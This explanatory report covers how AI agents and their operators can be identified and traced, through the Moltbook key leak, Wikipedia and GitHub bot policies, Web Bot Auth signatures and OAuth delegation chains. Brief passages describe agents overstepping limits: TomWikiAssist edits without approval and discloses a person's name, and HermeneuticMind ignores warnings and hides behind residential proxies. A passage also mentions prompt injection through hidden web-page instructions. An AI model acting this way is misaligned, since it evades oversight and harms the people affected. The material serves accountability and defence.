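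Moltbook's open database contained the API key of every registered agent, so anyone who found it could post as any of them. Wiz was also able to edit existing posts without logging in. While this lasted, a post under an agent's name was no evidence that the agent or its owner had written it. Moltbook closed the hole a little over three hours after Wiz first got in touch, and later reset all the keys. New keys prevent further misuse, but they can't show which earlier posts were genuine.

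Fixing one of these weaknesses would have left the other two in place. A limit of one agent per person would not have protected the keys, keeping the keys secret would not have stopped an owner from typing posts by hand, and a perfect test for machines would still have let one person register a million real agents. In addition, 39% of the comments in Li's full dataset had a blank author field, which Li attributes either to automated commenting by the platform or to an attempt to hide who was responsible.

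### Following the handle to a person

Even a properly claimed agent could be hard to trace. Li examined 18,651 X accounts belonging to owners and found that 30.9% had no followers, which suggests that people had opened many of them just for Moltbook. Another 20.5% had fewer than ten. A new or quiet account can belong to an honest person, but it reveals little about who that person is.

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) reports researchers' search for ways to contact the owners of 1,494 agents, all of which had an X handle on record. When the researchers checked, 213 of those handles no longer led to a live account, because X had suspended them or their owners had renamed or deleted them. The researchers found a usable email address for only 58 agents. For another 1,180, the only route was a direct message on X, which the owner could ignore, and for 256 (17%) there was no route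 at all. A court could order X to hand over more information, but someone who just wanted an agent to stop would have no more ways to reach its owner than the researchers had.

Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported on 10 March that Meta had agreed to buy Moltbook. The Decoder quotes Meta's Vishal Shah as saying that Moltbook had established a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". At that point, Moltbook linked an agent to its owner through a post on X.

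Within days of the purchase, Moltbook changed its terms to make users fully responsible for what their agents did, according to Digital Today. The new terms clarify who should answer for an agent, but do not by themselves make that person easier to find. However, the site also reportedly cancelled all existing keys and required human verification before issuing new ones.

### Wikipedia, GitHub and X

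Older platforms have long had automated accounts and rules about who is responsible for them. Wikipedia's bot policy (May 2024 version) covers programs that edit the encyclopedia. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, sets rules for accounts in its *Terms of Service*, and its *Corporate Terms of Service* define a "machine account" as one that exists only to perform automated tasks. Twitter, now X, introduced a label for automated accounts in 2022. All three platforms connect the software to a human, but they differ in what they disclose and to whom.

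| Service | Whose details are on record | Who can see them | What can happen to a rule-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | The operator's own Wikipedia account, which may be a pseudonym | Everyone | Administrators can block the bot, and the operator may face sanctions |
| GitHub | A human who accepts the terms and gives an email address | GitHub | GitHub can suspend or close the account |
| X | The account of the person running the automated one | Everyone | X can suspend the account |

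Wikipedia is the strictest of the three. An operator must apply for approval of each task, say what the bot will do and how often it will run, and usually complete a supervised trial. The bot needs its own account, usually with a name ending in "Bot", and the account's page must prominently identify the operator's account. The operator must answer questions about the bot and repair any damage it causes. Any administrator can block a bot that runs without approval.

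The policy also covers bots that make edits at other people's request. The bot must verify who is asking, by a method that is hard to fake, and disclose that person's username, typically in the note attached to the edit. The public record therefore shows the bot, its operator and the person who asked for the change. If the travel site worked like this, readers could trace a review by Asha's assistant to both company A and Asha.

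GitHub requires and publishes less. Its terms require a human to create every account, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded in May 2026 that accounts registered by bots were not allowed. A user may have one free machine account alongside a free personal one, according to ConductAtlas's July record. Several people can direct a machine account, but the human who registered it is responsible for its actions. Under its *Terms for Additional Products and Features*, GitHub can respond to misuse of GitHub Actions, its service for running automated jobs, by stopping the jobs, disabling the code repositories or, in some cases, closing the account.

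An email address in GitHub's files does little to help an outsider identify an agent's operator. For example, when the agent MJ Rathbun attacked a programmer, its GitHub account didn't lead the programmer to an operator.

On X, the operator linked the automated account to their own, and the profile then displayed a label marking it as automated, along with the operator's handle. This showed readers whom to contact with a complaint. But when Twitter introduced the label, the account's owner had to switch it on, so an operator who wanted to pass a bot off as a person could leave it off.

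### An agent that named its own operator

Wikipedia's rules had an early test in March 2026, when an account called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing articles. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers noticed the style and flagged the account on 6 March. The agent replied that it ran on Anthropic's model Claude through OpenClaw. It also added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for the accuracy of its edits. The policy instead calls for the user account of a human who will take that responsibility.

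An administrator blocked the agent indefinitely for running unapproved bot scripts. Gizmodo reports that the agent acknowledged on its blog that the ban was in line with policy, since it had not applied for approval. Up to this point the rules had worked, because the administrator could stop the account from editing without knowing who the operator was, or even whether the account was really a machine.

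A few days later an editor asked the agent what its purpose had been, and its answer included the full name of its supposed operator. Wikipedia forbids people to reveal an editor's real identity without consent, but it wasn't clear whether any human was responsible for this disclosure. Nobody knew whether the name was right, either, since a language model can invent a name, and an operator could instruct an agent to give the name of someone they wanted to embarrass.

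The first attempt to stop the agent with a string of characters that triggers Claude's safety features worked, but the second failed. One editor checked the history of the agent's code on GitHub and found that someone had changed it between the two attempts. This suggested that a human was paying attention, which a name typed by the agent could not show. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) later named a technology executive as the operator.

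Wikipedia tightened its rules on text from language models that same month. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* describes a guideline that lets editors use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, but doesn't let the model add content of its own. But a rule about content won't identify an operator who chooses to stay hidden. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, services that route traffic through other people's home internet connections. Editors could block the agent's account, but they had no operator's account to link it to.

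### What model providers know about their customers

Many agents run on a model that their operator rents, so the model's provider can also ask who the operator is. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check that organisations had to complete to use some of its more advanced models through its API, though they could use other models without it. Somebody at the organisation had to submit a government identity document, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. A banned customer trying to return immediately would therefore need another person's document.

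In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies from using its services if they are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where Anthropic doesn't offer them, such as China. To enforce this rule, Anthropic has to check a customer's owners as well as its certificate of incorporation, because a genuine company in Singapore can have a parent in Beijing.

These checks give a name to the provider but not to the person affected by the agent's actions. A hotel with a suspicious booking would first have to work out which company's model was involved, then persuade that company, or a court, to match the booking to a customer. If the customer were company A, the hotel would still need A's records to identify Asha. A provider's checks also don't cover an operator who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

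### Would a public register help?

Each of these services keeps its own records. TomWikiAssist edited Wikipedia, kept a blog on GitHub and posted on Moltbook, and there was no common entry where an editor could look up who was running it. A public register could provide one. It would be most useful if a platform could check, when an agent opened an account, that the agent held the key listed in the register. (Signed web requests, which do this for websites, have started to make that practical.)

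Private registries already exist. Meta describes Moltbook as one, and the service behind *Moltbook Registration* can add an agent to Moltbook and another registry with one request. Being in two registries doesn't make an agent's owner easier to find if neither registry checked who the owner was. The registry in the A-corp proposal would be stricter about checking who owns an agent.

Governments are also interested in identifying their own agents. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer for the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system covering AI agents as well as people and devices. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), he said the government did not yet have one that worked across agencies and that his office planned to start testing tools that autumn. His main concern was deciding what each agent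 may do on government systems. A system for that purpose can stay internal, and it wouldn't help a member of the public trace a stranger's agent.

No state appears to require individual AI agents and their operators to be registered. China comes closest. The look-up platform that its internet regulator proposed in 2026 is in a non-binding guide, but China has binding rules on related matters. Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file details with the regulator, which publishes lists of the algorithms and the companies. Chinese law also requires online platforms to collect the real identities of people who post, so an agent that posts through a user's account there should be traceable to a person.

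The European Union's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems. Like China's list of algorithms, it lists systems by product and provider. If the EU extended it to booking assistants, the hotel in Lisbon could look up company A, but it would find the same entry for all million copies of A's assistant.

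## How can an agent prove its identity to a website it has never dealt with?

Finding company A in a register helps the hotel only if the booking came from A's assistant. On Wikipedia or GitHub, an agent has an account, so the platform can check a password or key it has seen before. The hotel in Lisbon has never dealt with the assistant, so it can judge it only by what arrives with the request.

Every web request can include a line called the User-Agent, in which the sender describes its own software. The assistant could put A's name there, but so could anybody else. Websites also use this line to decide how to display a page. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an agent working through the Chromium browser may therefore need to describe itself as Chromium.

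The internet address that a request comes from is harder to fake. Since 2006 Google has told websites how to use this address to recognise its crawler, the program that collects pages for its search engine. *Explaining verified bot* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a website looks up the hostname registered for the address and checks that it belongs to Google, then looks up that hostname and checks that it leads back to the same address. The second lookup is needed because an impostor can register a Google hostname for its own address, but can't make Google's domain point to that address.

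This works well for a company with its own network. But many agents run on computers rented from a cloud provider, which reassigns its addresses from one customer to another, so the hotel may be able to trace an address only to the provider. A could buy its own block of addresses, but Meunier and Major describe that as slow and expensive, and the addresses may come with a bad reputation from earlier use.

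A could also agree a secret password with each hotel, but with 50,000 hotels, it would have to do this 50,000 times before the assistant could search for a room. Using one password for all of them would be worse, since any hotel could then pose as A to the other 49,999.

### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth replaces the shared password with a digital signature. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for a large number of websites, proposed it in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is now working on it. For Asha's hotel search it would go like this:

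1. A creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on its own domain.
2. The assistant signs its request to the hotel's website with the private key and includes the directory's address.
3. The hotel's website fetches the directory over an encrypted connection and picks out the right public key.
4. It checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the website can log the directory's address next to the request. It also keeps a copy of the key, so the next request doesn't need another fetch.

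A and the hotel need no earlier contact, and A doesn't need anyone's permission to publish a key. Many websites leave the last two steps to a company such as Cloudflare that already screens their traffic.

The signature travels in three headers, which are lines of information that come before the main content of a request.

| Header | What it holds | In Asha's search |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | Where to find the public key | agent.company-a.example |
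| Signature-Input | What the signature covers, when it starts and expires, and which key to use | Covers the hotel's domain and the Signature-Agent line; created at 10:00:00, expires at 10:01:00; a fingerprint of A's public key |
| Signature | The signature itself | A long string of characters |

If somebody changes a covered part, for instance by replacing A's address with another company's, the check fails.

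### What the signature leaves uncovered

The signature in the table covers as little of the request as the draft allows. It covers the hotel's domain, so nobody can reuse it at a different hotel. But in what engineers call a replay, someone who got hold of the three headers from the price search could attach them to a booking request at the same hotel, and its website would accept the signature until 10:01:00.

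The assistant can make a replay less useful by also signing the requested page and the type of request, so that the signature for a search won't work for a booking. It can also make the signature expire early. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check whether it has already received a signature. The draft doesn't require such a check, but a website can add one by asking for a nonce, a number meant for one use, and refusing any number it has already received.

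The signature also doesn't cover the body of the request unless the agent adds a digest, which is a code computed from the body, and signs that as well. Meunier and Major left the digest out of the minimum because most automated traffic only fetches pages. But booking forms usually send the dates and the price in the body. If Asha and the hotel argued about which weekend the assistant had asked for, a minimal signature would help show that the assistant had contacted the hotel, but not what it had requested.

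Keys need replacing from time to time. A can publish a new key next to the old one, switch to it, and then delete the old one. Websites will still recognise the assistant, because they identify it by the directory's address rather than by the key.

A stolen key is a bigger problem, since the protocol has no way to cancel one. A can delete the key from its directory, but websites go on using their saved copies until those expire. In one of the draft's examples, copies last 24 hours. If A deletes a stolen key at noon, a website that fetched the directory at 11:59 could accept the thief's signatures until 11:59 the next day and would log them all as A's.

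### What a valid signature proves

Meunier and Major make clear that a valid signature under their protocol shows only that somebody who holds a key published at a certain web address signed the covered parts of the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether it has permission to do what it is asking. A fraudster could register a new domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly.

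A website can still link a request to the wrong address. Suppose the fraudster visits the hotel's website, which saves the fraudster's key. The fraudster then sends a second request, signed with the same key, but gives A's address in the Signature-Agent line. Software that checks only whether the key is saved will find it, confirm the signature and attribute the request to A. A could not notice, because the website never fetched A's directory. The draft therefore requires websites to look up the address and the key as a pair.

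The protocol's main purpose is to let the hotel tell that today's visitor is the one that behaved well, or badly, last month. That is useful only for agents whose operators want them to be recognised. An operator can drop one address and start again at another, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. The operator needn't even buy a new domain. Each subdomain can have its own directory, so someone who owns a single domain can create a thousand addresses at no cost. A website could treat all subdomains of a domain as one party, but it would then lump together unrelated customers of any hosting company that gives each customer a subdomain.

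### From a web address to a person

To trace the address to somebody who can answer for the booking, the hotel has to use information outside the signature, and it can start with the domain name. If A uses that domain for its business, the hotel can write to A. If the domain is unfamiliar, the company that sold it usually has a customer's name and payment details on file, but the public record often omits them, and the customer may have lied.

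A separate proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), defines a "Signature Agent Card", a file that can give the agent's name, its purpose, the expected number of requests and the operator's contact details, typically an email address. Almost every entry is optional, including the contact details. The operator fills in the card, so it has the same weakness as the self-declared Agent Cards in Google's A2A protocol. The proposal is also at an earlier stage than the signatures. The June 2026 version is an individual draft with several gaps marked "TODO", including one in the privacy section.

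Guerreiro and colleagues also describe registries, which are lists of web addresses that would help websites find these cards. Anybody could keep a registry on GitHub or an ordinary file server, and could restrict who reads it. They warn that malicious actors may register things that don't belong to them. How far a website can trust a listing therefore depends on what the registry's keeper checks.

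To become a Cloudflare "verified bot", according to *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (Rijo, 2026), a service must make more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, document its behaviour publicly and crawl only with website owners' explicit or implied consent. Search crawlers must also read robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that bots should not visit. Operators apply through Cloudflare's directory, BotBase, where software tests whether the addresses or signatures they submit work. Rijo reports that since August 2026 operators have been able to see why Cloudflare rejected them. The vetting covers the bot's conduct and technical set-up, but none of the conditions Rijo lists involves a passport or a company register, so Cloudflare may know a verified bot's operator only as an account.

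All of this identifies company A at best. The signature on Asha's booking doesn't distinguish her from A's other users. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) treats this as a central problem with agents that run on a company's servers, because websites see the intermediary but not the user. Cloudflare now offers websites a partial fix called a "Hashed User ID", a code that stands for one account. According to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026), it lets a website block one abusive user of a shared agent without blocking the others. The hotel could turn that user away without learning their name.

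### What Visa's protocol adds for merchants

Merchants have more at stake than most websites, because a mistake in either direction costs them money. For years their fraud checks treated software at the checkout as a bad sign. Now honest customers send agents to shop for them, and those agents set off the alarms, according to Worley (2026), in *The Bot-or-Human Question Has Stopped Working*. (Worley is an executive at SEON, which sells fraud checks.)

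In October 2025 Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses the same signatures as Web Bot Auth. Mastercard's Agent Pay also uses them. Mastercard and the bank Rabobank later completed the Netherlands' first card payment initiated by an agent.

In Visa's scheme, the signature identifies an agent that Visa has approved and shows whether the agent has come to browse or to pay. The agent can also send details that help the merchant recognise a returning customer, and payment information for checkout. If the hotel used the protocol, it could let Asha's assistant through its fraud checks, find her booking history and charge her card.

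The payment matters most for tracing because it links a disputed booking to Asha through the bank that issued her card, without relying on A's logs. This works only when an agent pays by card, so it doesn't help trace an agent that posts fake reviews, and a stolen card leads to the wrong person. Visa's approval of the assistant also doesn't show what Asha permitted it to buy.

### Who signs and who checks in late 2026

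Several of the largest AI and cloud companies have started signing, mostly in a limited way.

| Company | What it signs | What a website learns |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Some requests from Google-Agent, which browses on users' behalf | The request came from agent.bot.goog |
| OpenAI | Requests from ChatGPT's agent | The request came from OpenAI's service |
| Amazon | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, where customers run their own agents | The request came from Amazon's service, but not which customer's agent sent it |
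| Meta | A small number of requests from its personal agent, Muse, and a search crawler | The request came from Meta |

Amazon's signatures are the least useful for finding an operator. The whole service uses one key, so a website can't tell from the signature which business is running an agent. Amazon plans to give customers their own keys.

Meta hasn't announced that it is signing anything. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of the security company DataDome noticed the signatures in web traffic and dated the first ones to about 12 October. Segura called the number of signatures "relatively small" but gave no count.

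Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai verify signatures for the websites they serve, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, and DataDome does so for Meta's. In August 2026 Lumar, which makes tools for analysing websites, rated the protocol as in early production and still niche on the open web. Websites can also verify signatures themselves, as Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains, but Google advises them to keep relying mainly on internet addresses and to treat signatures as an extra.

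The companies involved don't seem to have published what share of automated traffic carries a signature. Bots made 57.4% of requests for web content in June 2026, according to Cloudflare figures reported by PPC Land, though many of those bots are crawlers rather than agents carrying out tasks for someone.

Much agent traffic may never carry a signature. *Know Your Agent*, a briefing by Loosemore (2026), observes that some agents work inside the user's own browser or app, where they may look like an ordinary logged-in customer to a website. Some companies also don't want their agents recognised. Perplexity, for example, refused to identify its shopping agent to Amazon.

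The standard is unfinished, and its details could still change. An IETF working group adopted it on 1 September 2026. For about ten months before that, the group had no documents of its own, although companies were already using the protocol. Meunier and Major's draft of that date is intended to become a formal standard. As is routine for IETF drafts, it will expire, on 5 March 2027, unless a newer version replaces it.

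### Who decides which agents get in?

Anyone can publish a key, but critics worry about the companies that check the keys. Cloudflare proposed the protocol and employs one of the draft's two authors. It verifies signatures across its network, runs the directory that determines which bots count as verified, and lets its customers block AI crawlers or charge them for access.

Cloudflare brought signatures into its verification programme on 1 July 2025 and began testing a system for charging crawlers the same day. Crawlbase, which sells crawling tools and so has an interest in keeping access free, expects the web to split into one lane for signed traffic and another for unsigned traffic. Digital Matters' *BotBase* (2026) objects that Cloudflare now generates websites' robots.txt files as well as deciding which bots are legitimate.

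Cloudflare's minimum traffic requirement for verified bots hurts small operators most. If Asha wrote her own agent and it made ten requests a day, she could sign its requests as securely as Google signs its own, but the agent would fall short of the 1,000 requests a day that Cloudflare requires. A website that let in only verified bots would turn it away however well it behaved.

The protocol's designers have some good replies. Signing is optional, and each website decides how to treat signed and unsigned requests. Meunier and Major add that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is a machine or is hiding anything. Registries can be open, so an association of hotels could keep its own list and ignore Cloudflare's. Cloudflare's customers have the final say over what reaches their websites. The company has also set itself the condition that anyone must be able to build their own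 browser or device and still use the web, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a summary of a Cloudflare post.

These replies are right about the protocol, but in practice signing stops being optional once enough important websites require it, and some advisers already recommend that they do. Loosemore's checklist for agents that ask to do something consequential begins with the operator's signature: "No signature, no entry." Being listed in an open registry proves little if anyone can join, but if somebody vets the entries, that person becomes a gatekeeper. A website that can choose among several registries is less dependent on any one of them.

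OpenID, introduced in 2005, is a discouraging precedent. It let people use their own web address as their identity, with no gatekeeper, but almost nobody did because typing an address to log in was too much trouble, according to the OpenID Foundation's *How we got here*. Three or four large companies now vouch for people on most of the consumer web instead. Web Bot Auth also uses a web address as an identity, but software can send one automatically with every request, so the cause of OpenID's failure may not apply. Websites could still come to rely on a few trusted companies, because a hotel, for example, has no time to investigate thousands of unfamiliar addresses and will gladly let someone else do it.

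Cloudflare's own analysis suggests that some of this conflict is unavoidable. In sysdesign-wiki's summary, a system can be at most two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable. The web has mostly been decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked bot can return under a new identity. Web Bot Auth stays decentralised and gives up the agent's anonymity, but because new addresses are so cheap, it gains much less accountability than that trade-off implies. This creates a demand for central vetting.

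Websites mostly don't use signatures to decide which agents to admit yet. Few requests carry signatures, so a website that refused unsigned requests would turn away most of its automated visitors, including many it wants. Upcoming standards work could change that. In November 2026, Cloudflare announced a "Trusted Agent Delegation" coalition to take its ideas about agents and their users to standards bodies, but Rijo notes that it didn't name the members.

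### A known agent can still do harm

Another objection is that proving an agent's identity answers the wrong question. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that a website can know "who's knocking" without knowing "whether to open the door". Meunier and Major would agree, since they let each website decide whether to admit an agent.

The objection has force even if A is an honest company with a perfectly secure key. If a user tells A's assistant to post fake reviews, or an attacker hides instructions in a web page that the assistant reads, the resulting requests will carry the same valid signature as Asha's. Identifying an agent doesn't make it follow a website's rules either. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's agent identifies itself but doesn't obey robots.txt, whereas the comparable agents from OpenAI and Anthropic do obey it.

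An agent can state its purpose in its card or in an extra header that it signs. The signature makes the statement hard to disown, but a fraudster can still sign a false statement.

Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduces a system that keeps checking whether verified bots respect robots.txt and slow down when a website signals that they are sending too many requests. Bots that abuse the network's trust can lose their verified status. These checks should catch a crawler that requests too many pages too quickly, but they are unlikely to catch an agent that follows both rules while making a single fraudulent booking.

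For cases like that, Loosemore recommends safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a new request for the person's confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the result. The hotel could email Asha before accepting any non-refundable booking, whether a person or an agent sent it. These measures also work on agents that don't sign their requests, so they are a better first defence than a signature.

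A signature is more useful after something has gone wrong, because the hotel then has an address to complain to and block in future. That gives A a reason to deal with its abusive users, since it has a business to protect, but somebody who can set up a new subdomain in a few minutes has no such reason.

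## How does the record survive when agents act for users and for each other?

A signed web request can lead the hotel in Lisbon to company A, but it doesn't identify Asha, whom the assistant was booking for, or company B, whose agent searched for the room. To find everyone involved, the hotel needs a record of who handed the job to whom.

### One name in the log, or two

Suppose Asha has a guest account with the hotel. Under impersonation, the hotel will log only Asha's name, whether she, her assistant or a thief made the booking. The hotel will also log the assistant's name under delegation.

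Impersonation can also happen without a shared password, through OAuth, the standard that lets people connect an app to their calendar without giving the app their password. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which the IETF published as standard RFC 8693 in January 2020, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define a way to swap one access token for another. The new token can support either impersonation or delegation, in which the agent keeps an identity separate from the user's. An impersonation token might work only once, or only for five minutes, but whoever receives it still can't tell the assistant from Asha. Limiting what an agent can do therefore doesn't by itself make the agent easier to trace.

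### What the token contains at each step

An authorization server is the software that checks who is asking for access and issues the tokens. Suppose the hotel runs one, and the assistant is trying to book a room through Asha's guest account.

1. Asha logs in to the server and approves the assistant. The server issues a token about her, which can include a "may_act" field naming the assistant as a party that may act for her.
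2. The assistant sends this token back to the server as the "subject token". It adds an "actor token", which establishes its own identity, and specifies where it wants to use the result.
3. The server checks both tokens against its own rules and issues a new one for the hotel's booking system.

If the assistant leaves out the actor token, the server can issue only an impersonation token, because Asha is the only party it can identify.

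| Field | What it holds | Under impersonation | Under delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iss | Who issued the token | login.hotel.example | login.hotel.example |
| aud | Which service should accept it | bookings.hotel.example | bookings.hotel.example |
| sub | The subject, for whom the agent acts | asha | asha |
| act | The actor, which makes the request | (absent) | assistant.company-a.example |
| scope | What the token permits | search book | search book |
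| exp | When it expires | 10:05 | 10:05 |

Now suppose the hotel has a special price for members, and the assistant asks B's agent to look it up. The assistant gets another token from the server, this time for use with B. Leaving out the expiry time, it contains:

```
{
  "iss": "login.hotel.example",
  "aud": "search.company-b.example",
  "sub": "asha",
  "scope": "search",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant.company-a.example" }
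}
```

B's agent can't use this token at the hotel's booking system, because the audience field names B. It exchanges the token at the same server, adds an actor token of its own, and receives:

```
{
  "iss": "login.hotel.example",
  "aud": "bookings.hotel.example",
  "sub": "asha",
  "scope": "search",
  "act": {
    "sub": "search.company-b.example",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant.company-a.example" }
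  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the agent making the request, and earlier actors are nested inside it. The hotel can trace the request back from B's agent to A's assistant and then to Asha.

### How much weight the earlier names carry

When the hotel decides whether to allow a request, the standard requires it to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". The hotel can therefore turn B's agent away because of something B did, but not because A's assistant handled the job before it. If the hotel wants to ban A's assistant altogether, its authorization server has to refuse to issue the token. B's agent also can't gain extra access from a well-regarded agent earlier in its chain.

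After a dispute, the hotel can use all the names, because the rule covers only access decisions. But if nothing depends on the earlier names when the request arrives, a mistake in them may go unnoticed until somebody needs them.

The names are also only as reliable as the server that recorded them. Jones and colleagues let each server decide whether to name an actor, and they allow but do not require a chain of earlier actors. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, object that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain from one exchange to the next. They propose six formats, some of which reveal only part of the chain, and distinguish chains that the parties declare from chains that a recipient can verify. The number of entries in a chain can also exceed the number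 of agents, because some software lists an agent twice if it exchanges a token twice.

### Smaller permissions at each handover

The token for B's agent allowed it to search but not to book, although Asha had allowed the assistant to do both. This restriction limits the damage B's agent can do. It also helps with tracing, because if the hotel enforces the limit, investigators can rule out B's token as the source of the booking.

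Jones and colleagues suggest narrowing permissions like this but don't require it. Scopes are also imprecise, because a scope is only a list of words such as "search" and "book". A later OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows requests to include structured details, such as two dates and a limit of €150.

With token exchange, an agent has to go back to the server for every narrower token. Macaroons, which Google researchers proposed in 2014, let an agent narrow a token itself. The server computes a code from the token's contents and a secret key. To add "no more than €150", the agent computes a new code from those words, using the old code as the key, and passes on the token with the new code in place of the old one. The next agent can add another restriction in the same way but can't remove one, because that would require the old code, which it never received. The server has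 the secret key, so it can check the final code by repeating the calculation. But the restrictions don't show which agent added them unless the agents include their names.

Narrowing caps the spending each token allows, but not the total. If the assistant gives three sub-agents a limit of €150 each, they could each book a €150 room and leave Asha with a €450 bill without exceeding their limits. To prevent that, a payment service or some other central party has to keep a running total.

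A thief who used the assistant's stolen bearer token would also make the record wrong, because the hotel's log would show the assistant acting for Asha. An existing OAuth standard, DPoP, ties the token to a cryptographic key, so the thief would have to steal the key as well. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the IETF's OAuth working group discussed another way to tie tokens to keys, using the type of signature that Web Bot Auth relies on.

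### Google's signed mandates for payments

These tokens record what a server allowed the assistant to do after Asha approved it, but none of them contains anything she signed. For purchases, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, adds "mandates", signed statements of what the user agreed to buy.

In Google's first published version, the procedure depends on whether Asha is there when the assistant pays. If she is, the hotel signs an offer that contains the room, dates and price. Her device displays the offer and she approves it by signing with a key, which produces a "cart mandate". If she won't be there, she signs an "intent mandate" in advance. It can include a price limit, an expiry time, whether the purchase must be refundable, and the assistant's restatement of her request in ordinary language. The card network and her bank learn from a separate "payment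 mandate" that an agent took part and whether she was present.

The disputed booking was a non-refundable room for the wrong weekend at €210 a night. If Asha had signed an intent mandate for a refundable room at no more than €150, the booking would have broken two of her conditions. The payment might not have gone through, and if it had, she would have had good evidence for a refund. If instead she had signed a cart mandate with the wrong dates, the evidence would have favoured the hotel.

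The restatement is a weak point. If Asha asks for "next weekend" and the assistant writes down the wrong dates, she may sign without noticing, and her signature will confirm the assistant's mistake. Mandates, like Visa's protocol, help only with purchases.

### Credentials that other organisations can check

AP2's mandates are a kind of verifiable credential, for which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a general standard. An issuer signs a statement about somebody, and the holder keeps it and shows it when necessary. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the signature without contacting the issuer. A business register could give A a credential confirming that A is a registered company, and A's assistant could show it to any hotel. The tokens above identify the assistant only by the name "assistant.company-a.example", which a credential like this could connect to a company with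 a postal address.

Anyone can issue a credential, though, so the hotel still has to decide which issuers to trust. There is also no agreed way to use credentials to show that an agent has authority to act. Model Context Protocol Identity is a proposed framework for agents' identity, delegation and accountability. Its supporters presented it to a W3C community group in April 2026, according to W3C's *CCG Atlantic* minutes (2026).

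The IETF has many drafts on the subject, including two called AAuth. Flanagan (2026) tries to sort out the drafts in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* Dick Hardt's AAuth gives each agent its own key for signing requests, and the OpenID Foundation is now using his proposal as an input to its own work. The other AAuth, from Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. Its early versions dealt with agents that talk to people by phone or text message, where there is no browser window to show the usual approval page.

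The AI Identity Management System (AIMS) is mainly a plan for fitting existing standards together. It comes from the IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with the identity of "workloads", meaning running software. The group is also writing a standard for credentials that tie a workload's identity to a key. That draft had reached the group's final round of comments by July 2026, according to the IETF's meeting notes, and its editors hoped to finish by November.

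All this work requires deciding what an identifier refers to. Flanagan reports that at the IETF's November 2026 meeting, the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed whether OAuth's identifiers stand for a piece of software or one running copy of it, a distinction engineers haven't always made precisely.

| Mechanism | What it adds to the record | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | The subject, the actor and sometimes earlier actors | Published IETF standard |
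| DPoP | A link between a token and a key | Published IETF standard |
| Verifiable credentials | Signed statements that other organisations can check | Published W3C standard |
| Workload credentials | A link between a running program and a key | IETF working-group draft |
| AIMS | A plan for combining identity standards | IETF working-group draft |
| Hardt's AAuth | A key for each agent | Individual draft, also under discussion at the OpenID Foundation |
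| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | A way for agents to get a user's approval through OAuth | Individual draft |
| Verifiable actor chains | Evidence about the earlier actors | Individual draft |
| AP2 | The user's signed approval of a purchase | Google's own protocol |

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, so its existence doesn't mean the IETF supports it. A working-group draft has more backing, because a group has agreed to develop it, but the group can still change or abandon it.

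### When the companies have separate identity systems

In the worked example, the hotel's server issued every token, and A and B both dealt with it. In practice, each company has its own identity system. Asha may be user 4471 in A's system and guest 88 in the hotel's. The hotel has no particular reason to trust a token from A's server, and accepting one would mean relying on A to have identified its customers correctly. A hotel might rely on a large company for that, but not on an agent that Asha wrote herself.

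Someone also has to translate between the two systems, which can drop earlier actors from the record. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to represent an actor across different kinds of token, or to show what kind of actor it is. Two companies could therefore each keep careful records and still be unable to match them.

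Some steps don't use OAuth. In a May 2026 mailing list discussion of the IETF's proposed work on auditing agents, the engineer Kieran Sweeney asked for guidance on chains in which one step relies on a cookie, an API key or a company's own session token. Suppose B's agent gets its prices from a wholesaler and identifies itself with B's API key. The wholesaler's log will show B's key but nothing that identifies Asha or A. B could connect the wholesaler's entry to Asha's search if it kept a record of both, but nobody can make that connection if B deletes the record or goes out of business.

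### When the agent outlives the session

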